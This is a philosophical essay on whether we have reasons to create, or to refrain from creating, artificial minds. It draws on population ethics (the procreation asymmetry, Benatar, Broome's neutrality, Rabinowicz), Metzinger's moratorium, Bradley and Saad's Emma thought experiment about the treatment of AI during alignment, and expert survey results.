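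Frick anticipates part of this objection. He admits that a standard we can comply with by creating no one is itself asymmetrical, and that starting from such a standard would beg the question. So he first argues that people's welfare matters only because people matter, and the dispute depends on whether that argument succeeds.

Chappell objects that Frick merges two ideas: that our reasons should be directed at individuals, and that those reasons are conditional on the individuals' existence. A utilitarian can accept the first without the second. If I think about a particular mind I could build, the good life it would have can be my reason to build it, even if I am not trying to increase total wellbeing.

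Frick says that if a happy person never exists, there is nobody whose lack of happiness we could regret. Chappell also objects that, by the same reasoning, if a miserable person never exists, there is nobody whose lack of misery we could be glad about. Frick replies that a person's misery can be a reason against an outcome in which she would exist, even if she doesn't exist now and never will. Chappell answers that her happiness could equally be a reason in favour of such an outcome.

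The phrase "for her sake" doesn't settle the matter either. Aaron distinguishes a thin sense, in which we act for a person's sake if our reason is what would be good or bad for her, from a thick sense that presupposes that she exists. In the thin sense, we can create a happy person for her sake and avoid creating a miserable person for hers. In the thick sense, it seems we can do neither. So neither sense gives us the asymmetry unless we add something.

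These objections succeed against the claim that the asymmetry follows from valuing people for their own sake. They are weaker against the more modest claim that someone could consistently accept the asymmetry and still care which of two people we create. Frick shows how this is possible, and he says he isn't offering a knock-down argument against the total view. The objections also don't establish a duty to create successors. Deriving that duty requires the negative conditional reason, or something like it, and the idea of an end in itself supplies neither Frick's reason nor Aaron's.

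### Whether creating someone is like making a promise

If the argument about why people matter is inconclusive, the view depends more on the analogies, and Aaron doubts that they can support it. Suppose you are going to bring a friend some cookies. Promising beforehand usually adds nothing good, so even someone who wants to promote the good has no reason to make the promise. Breaking it would be bad, because it would disappoint your friend and damage her trust. Making and keeping a promise is thus typically neutral in itself, whereas a happy life is good for the person who lives it.

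Frick could reply that a happy life may be good for the person who lives it without making the world better. Aaron answers that we would then need to explain why a happy life doesn't make the world better if a miserable life makes it worse, and that the analogy with promises can't explain this.

The comparison with justice has a similar weakness. If treating people unjustly is bad and treating them justly is neutral, someone who promotes the good has no reason to create additional just people. If justice matters only because it makes people's lives better, the example repeats the original claim about creating good lives. Aaron also suggests that justice may give existing people no reason to deal with one another, only reasons to be just once they do. Welfare is different, because we have reason to make existing people happy.

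Aaron also attacks an analogy that Frick uses to support the Selection Requirement. Frick asks us to imagine hiring one of two workers for the same money. Both would receive adequate pay, but one would keep less because of high taxes. Frick thinks we have reason to hire the one who would keep more, even if the total good done is the same. In Aaron's more precise version, one graphic designer would receive $4,000 after tax and the other $5,000. Each would buy the same computer, which costs the first $2,000 and the second $3,000 because of an import tax. Both would have $2,000 left, with the same buying power. In Aaron's experience, people then judge that it doesn't matter whom we hire. If so, the preference for the worker who keeps more came from the good we expected the money to do.

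This doesn't show that we should be indifferent between a being at welfare level 50 and one at 80, where the difference is real. But it leaves the Selection Requirement with little support beyond the verdict it was meant to explain.

Chappell raises another problem with comparing different kinds of being. If we measure each life against the best life that individual could have, a worm at 100% of its small capacity does better than a person at 99% of hers. Frick can avoid this by using one absolute scale, as he says he does. But then we have to regard a happy chicken's life as falling short because it isn't as rich as a human's, and nobody has reason to regret that for the chicken's sake. Likewise, a human whose life rates 50 on that scale may have no reason to regret that she isn't an artificial mind whose life rates 80. If so, Frick's explanation of the Selection Requirement works best when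 we choose between beings of the same kind, and is weakest when we choose between a human and a successor.

Chappell finds the comparison with promises disrespectful as well as unhelpful. If keeping a promise is only ever neutral, the analogy implies that a person's existence can be bad or neutral but never good. One could reply, using Dworkin's example, that we can think a painting wonderful and be very glad we have it without thinking that anyone had a duty to paint it. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that the existence of valuable things can be good, and must then explain why that gives us no reason at all to create them.

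### Aaron's Less Bad Theory

After criticising Frick's defence of the asymmetry, Aaron (2023) proposes a different one in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*. On this view, we have moral reasons to prevent what is bad for individuals but none to promote what is good for them. The asymmetry follows because a miserable life is bad for whoever lives it, which gives us a reason not to create it, while the goodness of a happy life gives us no reason to create it.

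Aaron counts unfulfilled potential as bad in order to explain the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman can have either a child who will live thirty happy years or a different child who will live seventy, and neither life contains any pain. The thirty-year life falls further short of what a human life can be, so she has a reason to have the other child. Aaron measures potential by the kind of being an individual is, not by what that individual could have achieved. A boy born with a severe and incurable impairment may fulfil his own potential, but we still think he has suffered a misfortune that a dog with the same level of welfare has not.

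This view has plausible results for animals. We could create a thousand crabs that live for about four years with mild bodily pleasures, or a thousand humans whose lives are just as short and simple. The total welfare is the same, but creating the humans seems worse, and Aaron can say that the humans would miss nearly everything a human life can contain. But he thinks we have no reason to create a flourishing human rather than a flourishing cat, even though the human's life would be much better.

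If there is no reason to promote the good, it may seem wrong to make existing people happier. Aaron replies that helping them reduces their unfulfilled potential. He allows that some potential may always go unfulfilled, but he gives less weight to missing out on a level of welfare that members of one's kind are unlikely to reach. So we needn't pity someone who fails to live a million happy years as much as someone who dies at fifteen.

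One objection is that every life contains something bad, which would give us a reason never to create anyone. Aaron answers that the good in a life can justify the bad without being a reason to create that life, as a lamppost can hold back a dog tied to it without pulling the other way. In the terms used earlier, the good has justifying weight but no requiring weight. This makes the theory more uniform than one that treats the good as a reason when we consider existing people but not possible ones.

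On this theory, whether we may create someone also depends on what else we could do. If the only options are creating someone who would live thirty happy years and creating no one, both are equally acceptable. But if we could instead create someone who would live seventy, creating the first person becomes worse than creating no one. Aaron defends this by comparing it with rescues. You may refuse to make a great sacrifice that would prevent one miserable life, but if the same sacrifice could prevent two such lives, it would be perverse to make it and prevent only one.

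The theory has some surprising implications for successors. Suppose that humans can fairly easily reach a welfare of 60 and artificial minds of a certain kind a welfare of 200. In the selection case, the human at 50 would fall 10 points short and the mind at 80 would fall 120 short. If shortfall is all that counts, we have a reason to create the human, even though the mind would have a better life. This matches Aaron's verdict about crabs, but it means that a being's enormous capacity for happiness would count against creating it.

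We would also have to decide what kind a newly designed mind belongs to. An engineer could describe each design as its own kind. The 100,000 tiny minds, each with a welfare of 1, would then have no unfulfilled potential if their design allowed nothing better. Aaron thinks his account of potential works well for kinds that actually exist, but he notes that merely possible kinds might require something more, such as an idea of what is compatible with an individual's dignity or purpose. Until someone works that out, the theory is a better guide to choosing among human children than to designing successors.

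### What we would owe to successors who will exist anyway

None of these views lets us neglect successors whom someone will build anyway. A government that can't stop a foreign company from building minds can't treat their non-existence as an option. The thought behind Rule 1 then applies to the government too, so it has reason to do what it can to ensure the minds have lives worth living.

Frick doesn't think it is enough to give a mind a life barely worth living. If a small change to the software would raise a mind's welfare from 50 to 80 without making it a different mind, we have a reason to make the change. Other considerations can outweigh this reason, and it may weaken as the mind becomes better off, but it doesn't disappear once the mind's life is good. A Kantian would add that a rational mind has ends of its own, so if it would rather study beetles than be slightly happier, its designers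 should help it study beetles.

Fulfilling these duties could take a lot of resources, since a super-beneficiary may have a strong claim to them once it exists. Someone who accepts conditional reasons could therefore decide not to create super-beneficiaries because she takes their claims seriously and doubts that we would meet them, just as an honest person avoids making a promise she expects to break.

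Someone who holds this view would object if owners deleted a mind whenever a slightly happier one could use the same hardware. The running mind has a claim to continue, while its possible replacement has no claim to be created. Copying makes this distinction harder to apply. If a copy would be a new person, the good life it would have gives us no reason to make it. If it would be the same person continuing, copying may be the only way to save that person when the old hardware fails.

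## Arguments that successors ought not to be created

If a successor would be an end in itself, we could not treat it as a mere tool, which removes the usual motive for building machines. Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, asks why anyone would go on making robots that are persons, since we mostly make robots to do our work and would have no right to exploit these. Lacking a motive to create successors is not itself a reason against creating them, but several philosophers argue that doing so would be wrong. Agar appeals to what existing humans would lose, while most of the others appeal to the successors' interests.

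### Benatar's asymmetry

The philosopher David Benatar argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. If a person exists, her pain is bad and her pleasure is good. If she never exists, Benatar thinks the absence of her pain is good, although nobody enjoys it, but the absence of her pleasure isn't bad, because it deprives nobody. His case against creating people then runs roughly as follows:

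1. The absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone.
2. Every life contains some pain or other harm.
3. So coming into existence is always a harm.
4. It is wrong to impose such a harm on someone without a justification, and the good things in her life don't provide one.
5. So it is wrong to create anyone.

Suppose an artificial mind's life would contain 90 points of good and 10 of bad. A total theorist counts creating it as a gain of 80. On Benatar's view, the 90 points are no advantage over never existing and the 10 points are a disadvantage, so it would be better not to create the mind. His view implies the same about a blissful life that contained a single pinprick.

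Benatar acknowledges in *Every Conceivable Harm* that many people resist this conclusion. He supports the first premise by arguing that it explains other judgments we already make. One is the procreation asymmetry. Another is that we feel sad for people who suffer on a distant island, but not because an uninhabited island has no happy people on it. But Frick's conditional reasons and Aaron's Less Bad Theory would also explain these judgments, and neither implies that a good life harms the person who lives it. So we can keep the judgments without accepting Benatar's premise.

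The second premise holds for humans, who all get ill and lose people they love, but an engineer might be able to build a mind that never experiences anything bad. Benatar's argument would then give no reason against creating that mind, and no reason for creating it either, because the absence of its pleasure would not be bad if it were never created. The prohibition therefore applies unless we can assure successors of lives with nothing bad in them, even if their lives would be good overall.

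*Future minds and a new challenge to anti-natalism* (2021) presents this prospect as a problem for antinatalists. If later generations could create beings whom existence doesn't harm, perhaps we should have children now so that someone can eventually create them. A defender of Benatar can answer that having these children would still harm them for the sake of others, and that in a world with no people, no one would be deprived by the absence of such beings.

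### Whether the same objections forbid having children

Someone who rejects Benatar's argument might still oppose creating artificial minds because they could suffer or because they can't consent to being created. Chomanski (2021), in *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, examines three arguments against creating potentially conscious AI and concludes that each, applied consistently, makes having children morally problematic at best. Children can't consent to being created either, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the arguments for antinatalism.

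Chomanski also argues that antinatalists can accept some kinds of conscious AI. Some objections to procreation concern features of human life that a designed mind might lack. For example, some antinatalists say that parents exploit babies to get fully formed adults. This objection would not apply to an engineer who could make an adult mind directly, but it would apply if the engineer had to put the mind through a long and confused infancy first.

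The philosopher Lang tries to show that we may have children but may not create sentient AI. Lang draws on Seana Shiffrin, who thinks it matters morally that parents impose burdens on a child without consent, even if the child's life is good overall. Shiffrin compares this to a rich man who drops gold on an island from a plane and breaks someone's arm. The islander may be better off on balance, but he still has a complaint. Lang replies that parents can usually expect their child to endorse having been created, without being deluded, but that engineers can't reasonably expect this of an AI.

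The requirement that the endorsement be undeluded matters because an engineer could design a mind to say it was glad to exist. But Lang's argument depends on how little we know about artificial minds. If thousands of them had lived freely and almost all were glad of it, we could expect the same of the next one. Someone would have to create the first ones without this evidence, unless they were uploads. A person can agree to become an upload, but if the upload is a new person, someone else gave that agreement.

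### Metzinger's moratorium

The German philosopher Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial suffering*, calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. His term for such consciousness is *synthetic phenomenology*. He fears an "explosion of negative phenomenology", in which conscious machines multiply and the amount of suffering in the world rises enormously. His argument has roughly this form:

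1. Any being that can suffer matters morally.
2. Research may produce machines that suffer, and people could copy them in huge numbers.
3. We don't yet understand consciousness well enough to prevent this suffering, or perhaps even to notice it.
4. When so much suffering is at stake, we should err on the side of caution.
5. So we should not pursue or risk artificial consciousness until we know more.

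In the Sentience Institute interview *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), Metzinger says that anyone who wants to minimise suffering should always be on the safe side. Taken strictly, this principle would also forbid having children, since some of them will suffer terribly. Most people want to weigh the suffering against the good. But a total theorist who does this could still accept a delay, for the same reason Bostrom gives for putting safety before speed in settling the stars.

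*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound and says he makes a category error, which means applying a concept to the wrong kind of thing. If computers are not the kind of thing that can suffer, the second premise is false and the ban is unnecessary. But then computers couldn't be happy either, and nobody would have a reason to create artificial minds for their own sake.

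It might also be possible to build conscious machines that don't suffer. Pain helps an animal protect itself, and a robot could perhaps withdraw its hand from a hot stove because of a warning signal that doesn't hurt. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) considers whether something could do the job of pain without suffering, but raises doubts about it. If those doubts are right, engineers may be unable to build a conscious machine that can protect itself without also making it able to suffer.

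Caviola and Saad asked respondents about a moratorium on digital minds until 2040, leaving aside whether anyone could enforce it. Only 8 of 65 thought it would be bad, and the median answer was mildly favourable. Supporters said it would give us time to study consciousness and design happier minds. Some respondents worried that a pause might never end or that research would move to less careful countries.

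Their most troubling worry is that computing power would keep growing during the pause. If it doubled every two years, it would grow 4,096-fold in 24 years. The first conscious system might then appear in millions of copies, before anyone had learned from a smaller number. A ban that ended this way could cause the explosion of suffering Metzinger fears. But he proposes replacing the original ban, step by step, with more precise restrictions as evidence comes in, so his argument applies only until we can reliably prevent suffering, whenever that is.

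### Emma and wrongful creation

An artificial mind might also suffer because of what its makers do to it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds a digital emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first Emma is barely coherent. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mind resembles that of a dreaming or psychotic person, and it takes about another million years before she can think clearly.

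OpenMind then has to *align* Emma, which means making sure her goals fit human values. It tricks her into believing she has escaped, and erases her memory when she makes the wrong choice. It makes her anxious or afraid when she has forbidden thoughts, and puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold. One stage lasts ten million years for Emma but less than two years for the company. OpenMind also deletes many copies of her, and finally sells her labour to the public.

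Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and exploitation. The list begins with creating her at all. They point out several differences from having a child:

- OpenMind creates Emma to use her, and doesn't plan to love her or make her happy for her own sake.
- It can foresee that aligning her will harm her, and that the harm won't be mainly for her benefit.
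- Because the process takes so long for her, the harm is far greater than in an ordinary human life.
- It may have to create and destroy many unaligned Emmas to get one that is aligned.
- A company has no welfare of its own, so creating Emma doesn't enrich its life as raising a child can enrich a parent's.
- It can't appeal to reproductive freedom, because Emma is dangerous enough that it must restrict her own freedom to reproduce.

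The argument's main premise is that it is wrong to create someone you will treat this way when you could choose not to create her. A person can accept that and still see nothing wrong with ordinary parenthood. The foreseeable harm seems to matter more than the company's motives, since a charity might create Emma out of love and still need to find out whether she was dangerous.

OpenMind could reply that Emma's life is good on balance and that she would never have existed without the testing. This is the non-identity problem again. OpenMind could even add a lot of pleasure to her life to make up for the harm, which Schwitzgebel calls *hedonic offsetting*. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for this, since most people prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that had happy lives. They also quote Schwitzgebel's point that having once helped a colleague get a large pay rise doesn't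 justify stealing $1,000 from her.

The comparison is imperfect because the colleague would have existed anyway. But a couple who had a child while planning to beat her would wrong the child even if her life were happy overall. OpenMind's reply also doesn't apply to the early Emmas, who may experience only confusion before the company deletes them. A later Emma's happiness does not compensate them, even if a total theorist would add her welfare to theirs.

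The company might also say that a less scrupulous rival will create Emma if it doesn't. Bradley and Saad answer that companies help to cause the race by reasoning this way. This is a good reason for the companies to stop together, but a less persuasive reason for one to stop alone if its rival will go ahead regardless.

This argument would no longer apply if OpenMind could align Emma without wronging her. Bradley and Saad don't claim that this is impossible, and they conclude that we should delay creating such systems until we have resolved the ethical problems. Aligning her without wronging her would be difficult, though. Saving backups might prevent some deletions from being deaths, but it would mean creating more Emmas. Asking for her consent wouldn't solve the problem either, because she can't consent to the process that first makes her able to consent, and nobody can give informed consent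 to a test that works only if they are deceived.

### What makers owe the minds they make

In "A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences" (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that an artificial being that is like us in every morally relevant way has the same moral standing as we do. They also argue that its makers owe it more than they owe a human stranger, and have duties similar to those of parents to a child, because they are responsible for its existence and much of its nature.

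Schwitzgebel and Garza also recommend that we avoid making AIs whose moral status is unclear. We might wrong such a machine by treating it as a thing when it is a person, or sacrifice human interests for it when it is only a thing. This advice rules out creating minds like the early Emmas. It permits machines that clearly have no experiences, and would also permit machines that clearly are persons if their makers could do what they owed them.

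Makers might try to ease their duties by designing a mind that wants what they want. The American philosopher Steve Petersen defends creating artificial servants who desire above all to serve us. Balistreri objects that such a servant would still be a slave, even if happy, because its makers have permanently taken away its chance to choose its own life.

Schwitzgebel and Garza, in an example that Bradley and Saad discuss, imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers designed it to want to dive into the sun. It sends back scientific data as it dies, feels intense pleasure, and approves of having been built this way. Nobody forces Sun Probe to do anything, but Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if its mission were trivial, it would lack self-respect and its makers would have done wrong. They also think that a mind should be able to reflect on its values and change them.

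Balistreri suggests that makers should educate a mind rather than program its goals. A robot child could grow up gradually, as engineers moved its memory into more adult bodies, and could later question what its parents had taught it. He overstates the contrast, because a mind must have some dispositions before anyone can teach it, and a designer has to choose them. But giving a mind curiosity and affection, as evolution gave us, is still different from making it unable to want anything except our comfort.

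These duties forbid the creation of artificial minds only by people who can't or won't fulfil them. Balistreri draws a similar conclusion about safety, and says that if we can't hope to influence intelligent machines for the better through education, we may have to prevent them from becoming persons.

### Conklin on resources and the climate

Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, begins with a concession to people who want to create successors. If we ought to maximise pleasure, she thinks, we may well have pro tanto duties to create super-beneficiaries. But she argues that stronger duties override them:

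1. Artificial minds need hardware and electricity, and producing these uses up scarce minerals and harms the climate.
2. A duty to create super-beneficiaries would probably require us to make more and more of them.
3. We would then run out of materials to repair or replace their hardware, and a worsening climate would threaten both them and us.
4. Our duty to avoid this danger is stronger than our duty to create them.
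5. So, all things considered, we ought not to create them.

Conklin models this on an argument by Hickey, Rieder and Earl, who held in 2016 that humanity should lower its birth rate to limit climate change. In both arguments, the value of a kind of being is a reason to have fewer such beings, so that the kind can survive.

Her premise about minerals looks weak. She emphasises rare earth metals, but the most common of these, cerium, is about as abundant in the Earth's crust as copper, and computer chips are mostly silicon, which is far more abundant. She doubts that recycling would work because we struggle to recycle even glass. But new glass is cheap, and people would have a much stronger motive to recover materials that somebody's life depended on.

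The premise about energy is harder to judge. Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ and draws 700 watts, so running one mind would take 100 chips and 70 kilowatts. Humanity uses about 2.4 kilowatts per person, counting transport and industry, so one artificial mind would use as much energy as 29 people. In a 2020 report on the brain's computing power, however, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match what the brain does. One chip could then run a mind on less than a third of the energy an average person uses. Conklin's premise is therefore plausible on Bostrom's estimate and false on Carlsmith's, and the harm to the climate also depends on how we generate the electricity.

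She argues that artificial minds would be especially vulnerable to disasters, since a spilled glass of water can ruin a computer. But earlier in the same paper she says that a mind spread over millions of devices could lose many of them without much harm. Copies in distant places would protect it from most floods and fires, though not from the collapse of the industry that makes its parts.

Efficient hardware wouldn't solve the problem if the population kept growing. If the number of minds doubled every year, a tenfold improvement in efficiency would postpone the limit by only 3.3 years. But a duty to maximise pleasure doesn't require growth that ends in ruin, because the pleasure in the later lives that ruin would prevent also counts. A careful utilitarian would create only as many minds at a time as the planet could sustain. So Conklin gives us a reason to create successors slowly or to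 wait for cleaner technology, but not to rule out ever creating them. She allows that the human duty to stop reproducing may be temporary.

### What experts expect

How urgent these arguments are depends on how soon people might create digital minds and how those minds would fare. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers and other academics. Respondents considered only digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. Their median estimate of the chance that someone would create one was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 73% at any time.

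Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and would exist by 2040, and then to predict whether the welfare of all digital minds ten years later would be positive or negative overall. Only 52 people answered. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median was 5 and the mean 4.4, but a fifth expected a negative total. Optimists thought engineers might design minds to be happy, while pessimists mentioned painful training and owners who would treat the minds as tools.

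Respondents disagreed about what share of digital minds people would create on purpose. Many said almost none, many said almost all, and the median answer was 37%. If most digital minds appear as by-products of other research, a ban on deliberately creating them would achieve little, which may be why Metzinger's proposal also covers research that knowingly risks creating them.

The sample is probably biased, perhaps partly because many of its members have ties to effective altruism or AI safety. Caviola and Saad compare their results with a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, which asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public when AI systems might have subjective experience. The researchers' median estimate of the probability was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and the public's was 30% and 60%. These figures are close to those of the smaller survey, but the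 researchers and the public may have given similar answers because neither group knows much about such a hard question.

### How uncertainty changes the value of creating a mind

Suppose that a machine has a chance *p* of being conscious and that, if it is conscious, it has a chance *q* of having a bad life. A good life has a welfare of 80, as before, and a bad one has a welfare of −*B*. If the machine isn't conscious, it has no welfare at all. The expected value of creating it is then

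*p* × [(1 − *q*) × 80 − *q* × *B*]

Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry leaves out the good lives, so for her the value is −*p* × *q* × *B*. Here are some results with invented probabilities:

| Chance of consciousness | Chance of a bad life | Total view, *B* = 80 | Total view, *B* = 400 | Asymmetry, *B* = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 57.6 | 28.8 | −36 |
| 90% | 20% | 43.2 | −14.4 | −72 |
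| 10% | 10% | 6.4 | 3.2 | −4 |
| 10% | 20% | 4.8 | −1.6 | −8 |

On the total view, the chance of consciousness affects the size of the result but not its sign. The result is positive only if *q* is below 80 ÷ (80 + *B*). This limit is 50% if a bad life is as bad as a good one is good, but only about 17% if it is five times as bad. A bad life could plausibly be that much worse, because a mind that can't die or complain might suffer for much longer than any human. We can't infer *q* from the survey, because the fifth of respondents who expected negative welfare were predicting the total for all digital minds, not the chance that a particular life would be bad.

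The chance of consciousness matters more when creating minds means giving something else up. In the replacement case, the 10 humans have a total welfare of 500. If *q* is 10% and *B* is 80, the 100 minds have an expected total of 6,400 × *p*, which exceeds 500 only if *p* is above about 8%. If *q* is 20% and *B* is 400, the humans are the better choice whatever the value of *p*.

Copying makes the risk worse in one way. If each of 100 children has an independent 20% chance of a bad life, most will almost certainly do well. But 100 copies of one mind in similar conditions might all flourish or all suffer. Suppose the copies would certainly be conscious and would all share the same fate, and that *B* is 400. Creating all 100 at once has an expected value of −1,600 on the total view. If we could instead create one, find out reliably how it fared, and create the other 99 only if its life was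 good, the expected value would be 6,320. The trial would not help if we had no reliable way to tell how the first copy fared.

Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry would still object to the trial, because by her count it has an expected value of −80 and no later benefit to offset it. But if somebody ran it anyway and the first mind flourished, that objection would not apply to creating the other 99.

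## Whether adding a good life can be morally neutral

Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry does not count a new mind's good life as a reason to create it. She only has to hold that adding a happy mind makes the world neither better nor worse, a view the philosopher John Broome calls the *intuition of neutrality*. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) says he shares the intuition but argues that we must give it up.

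We assume that adding a good life is morally neutral more often than we notice. When a government makes a road safer, the people it saves go on to have children and grandchildren, whose combined welfare is likely to be far greater than that of the people saved. Yet economists routinely ignore these descendants when they estimate the value of safer roads. A shortage of resources can't explain this, since living people use resources too, and we try hard to keep them alive.

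Almost nobody thinks it is neutral to add a life full of suffering, and some people think it is good to add an extremely happy one. Broome therefore applies the intuition only to lives within a *neutral range* of welfare levels. Suppose this range runs from 0 to 90, so that it includes the artificial minds, whose welfare is 80.

### Why the addition can't be exactly as good as adding no one

Suppose an engineer can create no one, create a mind with a welfare of 10, or create the same mind with slightly different software and a welfare of 40. Her choice affects nobody else. If "neutral" means "exactly as good", then adding the mind at either level is exactly as good as adding no one, so adding it at 10 is exactly as good as adding it at 40. But the mind is better off at 40 and nobody is worse off, so adding it at 40 is clearly better.

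The argument assumes only that two things equally as good as a third are equally as good as each other, and that an outcome is better if one mind has a better life and nobody has a worse one. Both assumptions are hard to deny. If they hold, at most one level of welfare can be neutral in this sense, as on a critical-level view.

### How a neutral addition can cancel a real loss

A defender of neutrality can give up the claim that adding a mind and adding no one are equally good. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to fight for France. Perhaps neither choice was better, but they weren't equal either, since a small improvement to one would not have made it better than the other. Such options are *incomparable*. If adding a mind at 10 and adding it at 40 are both incomparable with adding no one, the second addition can still be better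 than the first.

Broome thinks this leads to a worse problem. Consider one living human and one possible mind:

| Outcome | Human | Mind |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | Does not exist |
| B | 60 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 40 |

B adds a mind within the neutral range, so A is not better than B. C is better than B, because the mind gains 30, the human loses only 10, and the result is more equal. A is therefore not better than C, since otherwise it would also be better than B. Yet the human is 10 points worse off in C than in A, and the only other difference is an addition that we called neutral. A loss and a neutral change should together make C worse than A, but the addition has cancelled the loss. Broome calls neutrality that can do this "greedy".

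The effect can be very large. Suppose that one outcome is better than another only if it is better at every critical level in the neutral range. Suppose also that creating the 100 minds would ruin the lives of ten living humans, taking each from 50 to 0. The change in value is 100 × (80 − *c*) − 500, where *c* is the critical level. This is a gain of 7,500 with *c* at 0 and a loss of 1,500 with *c* at 90, so the outcome is neither better nor worse. If the project instead gave the living humans a total of 500 points, it would still not be better, because the change with *c* at 90 would be −500.

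Broome's example is global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people. It will also change how many people are ever born, and he thinks such changes tend to last forever. If these changes are greedily neutral, they will probably neutralize the badness of all the deaths, and we would have to conclude that global warming is not bad, which he finds absurd. Greedy neutrality would be just as awkward for an opponent of creating successors who hoped that neutrality would leave only the harms to humans to consider.

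We might avoid this conclusion by giving less weight to later welfare, since most changes in population take generations to build up. Broome objects that this would imply that the killing in Caesar's wars in Gaul was far worse than the killing in the Second World War. He adds that giving less weight to later welfare wouldn't help if the population changed unusually fast. We should expect such fast change in a population of minds that anyone with spare hardware can copy.

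### Rabinowicz's defence of incomparability

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that Broome's objection depends on an ambiguity. If adding a life left the value of the world exactly as it was, then combining that addition with a loss should still result in a loss. But the intuition was only that an added life makes the world neither better nor worse, which doesn't imply that we can ignore the life when we weigh up everything else.

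Incomparability makes neutrality consistent. But Broome wanted neutrality because it would let us set population aside when judging policies on roads and taxes, and incomparability doesn't let us do that.

Rabinowicz also argues that Broome's view is no better off. Broome thinks there is a single neutral level but its location is vague. Suppose two people with welfare levels of 30 and 40 both fall to 3, while a hundred new people join them at 3. If the neutral level is 1, the larger population is better, by 204 to 68. If it is 3, the smaller one is better, by 64 to 0. So if the neutral level could be anywhere between 1 and 3, it is indeterminate which population is better, despite the great loss to the original two. I don't see why that is easier to accept than incomparability.

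Broome also objects that incomparability seems ad hoc here. Sartre's student had to weigh love of his mother against love of his country, whereas adding a happy mind to the world only adds more of the same kind of value. Rabinowicz answers that one outcome is better than another if we ought to prefer it, and that sometimes it is permissible to prefer either. One person might welcome new minds whose welfare is above 20, and another only those above 60. Rabinowicz thinks it dogmatic to insist that only one threshold is permissible.

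Broome also argues that because the edges of the neutral range are probably vague, no welfare level would be definitely inside it. He assumes that if it is unclear whether one thing is better than another, it is also unclear whether the second is better than the first. Rabinowicz borrows a counterexample from Erik Carlson. Two philosophers are equally good except that one is a better speaker, and it is unclear whether speaking well makes someone a better philosopher. It is then unclear whether the better speaker is the better philosopher, but clear that the other one isn't. Similarly, adding a life near the top of the range may or may not improve the world, but it certainly doesn't make it worse.

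If Rabinowicz is right, we may prefer either outcome in the addition case: that the 100 minds exist or that the resources go unused. Nobody could then argue that we must create the minds to make the world better. But we could also permissibly prefer the outcome in which the minds exist and ten living humans are ruined. Anyone who objects to that outcome has to appeal to something other than how good it is, such as the humans' rights.

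In *Getting Personal*, Rabinowicz (2022) develops a different reading of the neutral range, on which a life within the range is also neutral for the person who lives it. This removes the gap between what is good for her and what is good for the world. But a mind at 80 has a life that is plainly good for it, so its life would fall above the range. Creating it would make the world better, which people who are "neutral about making happy people" wanted to deny.

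### Reasons that don't follow the ranking of outcomes

Another reply, which Broome leaves open, is that a couple would make the world better by having a child but have no responsibility to do so. The intuition that adding a good life is neutral would then be about what we must do, not about how good the world is.

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, denies that we have any requiring reason to make the world better as such. In his view, we must rescue a drowning child because there is an objection, from her point of view, to letting her drown. If we never create a happy mind, there is no point of view from which anyone could object.

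This settles which of the engineer's three options are permissible. Creating the mind at 10 when she could have created it at 40 would be wrong, because the mind would have a complaint. She may create it at 40 or create no one. Broome's argument doesn't apply, because being permitted to do either doesn't mean that the two options are equally good.

But a theory of reasons can run into structural trouble of its own. Pummer discusses a case, originally Parfit's, that we can restate with three possible minds:

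| Option | First mind | Second mind | Third mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 50 | Not created |
| Y | Not created | 100 | 50 |
| Z | 50 | Not created | 100 |

If we choose X, the second mind can complain that it would have had 100 under Y. Likewise, the third mind can complain if we choose Y instead of Z, and the first can complain if we choose Z instead of X. These complaints make every option look wrong, even though there seems to be nothing wrong with any of them. Pummer mentions several repairs, such as permitting whichever option faces the weakest objection, but doesn't settle on one. Since the three options have the same structure, permitting all of them seems reasonable.

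### A million minds, a thousand of them miserable

The asymmetry faces a harder test in populations where most lives are good and a few are bad. R. I. Sikora raised the problem in the 1970s, and McMahan has discussed it since. Suppose a company can create a million new minds or none. It knows that 999,000 of them would have a welfare of 80 and 1,000 would have a welfare of −80, but not which would be which.

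The good lives contain 79,920,000 points of welfare and the bad lives −80,000, so on the total view the million minds are worth 79,840,000. If good lives give us no reason to create anyone, only the −80,000 counts, and creating the million minds is just as wrong as creating the thousand miserable ones alone. The same reasoning seems to forbid having another human generation, because some people in every generation have terrible lives. Benatar would welcome that conclusion, but most people who accept the asymmetry would not.

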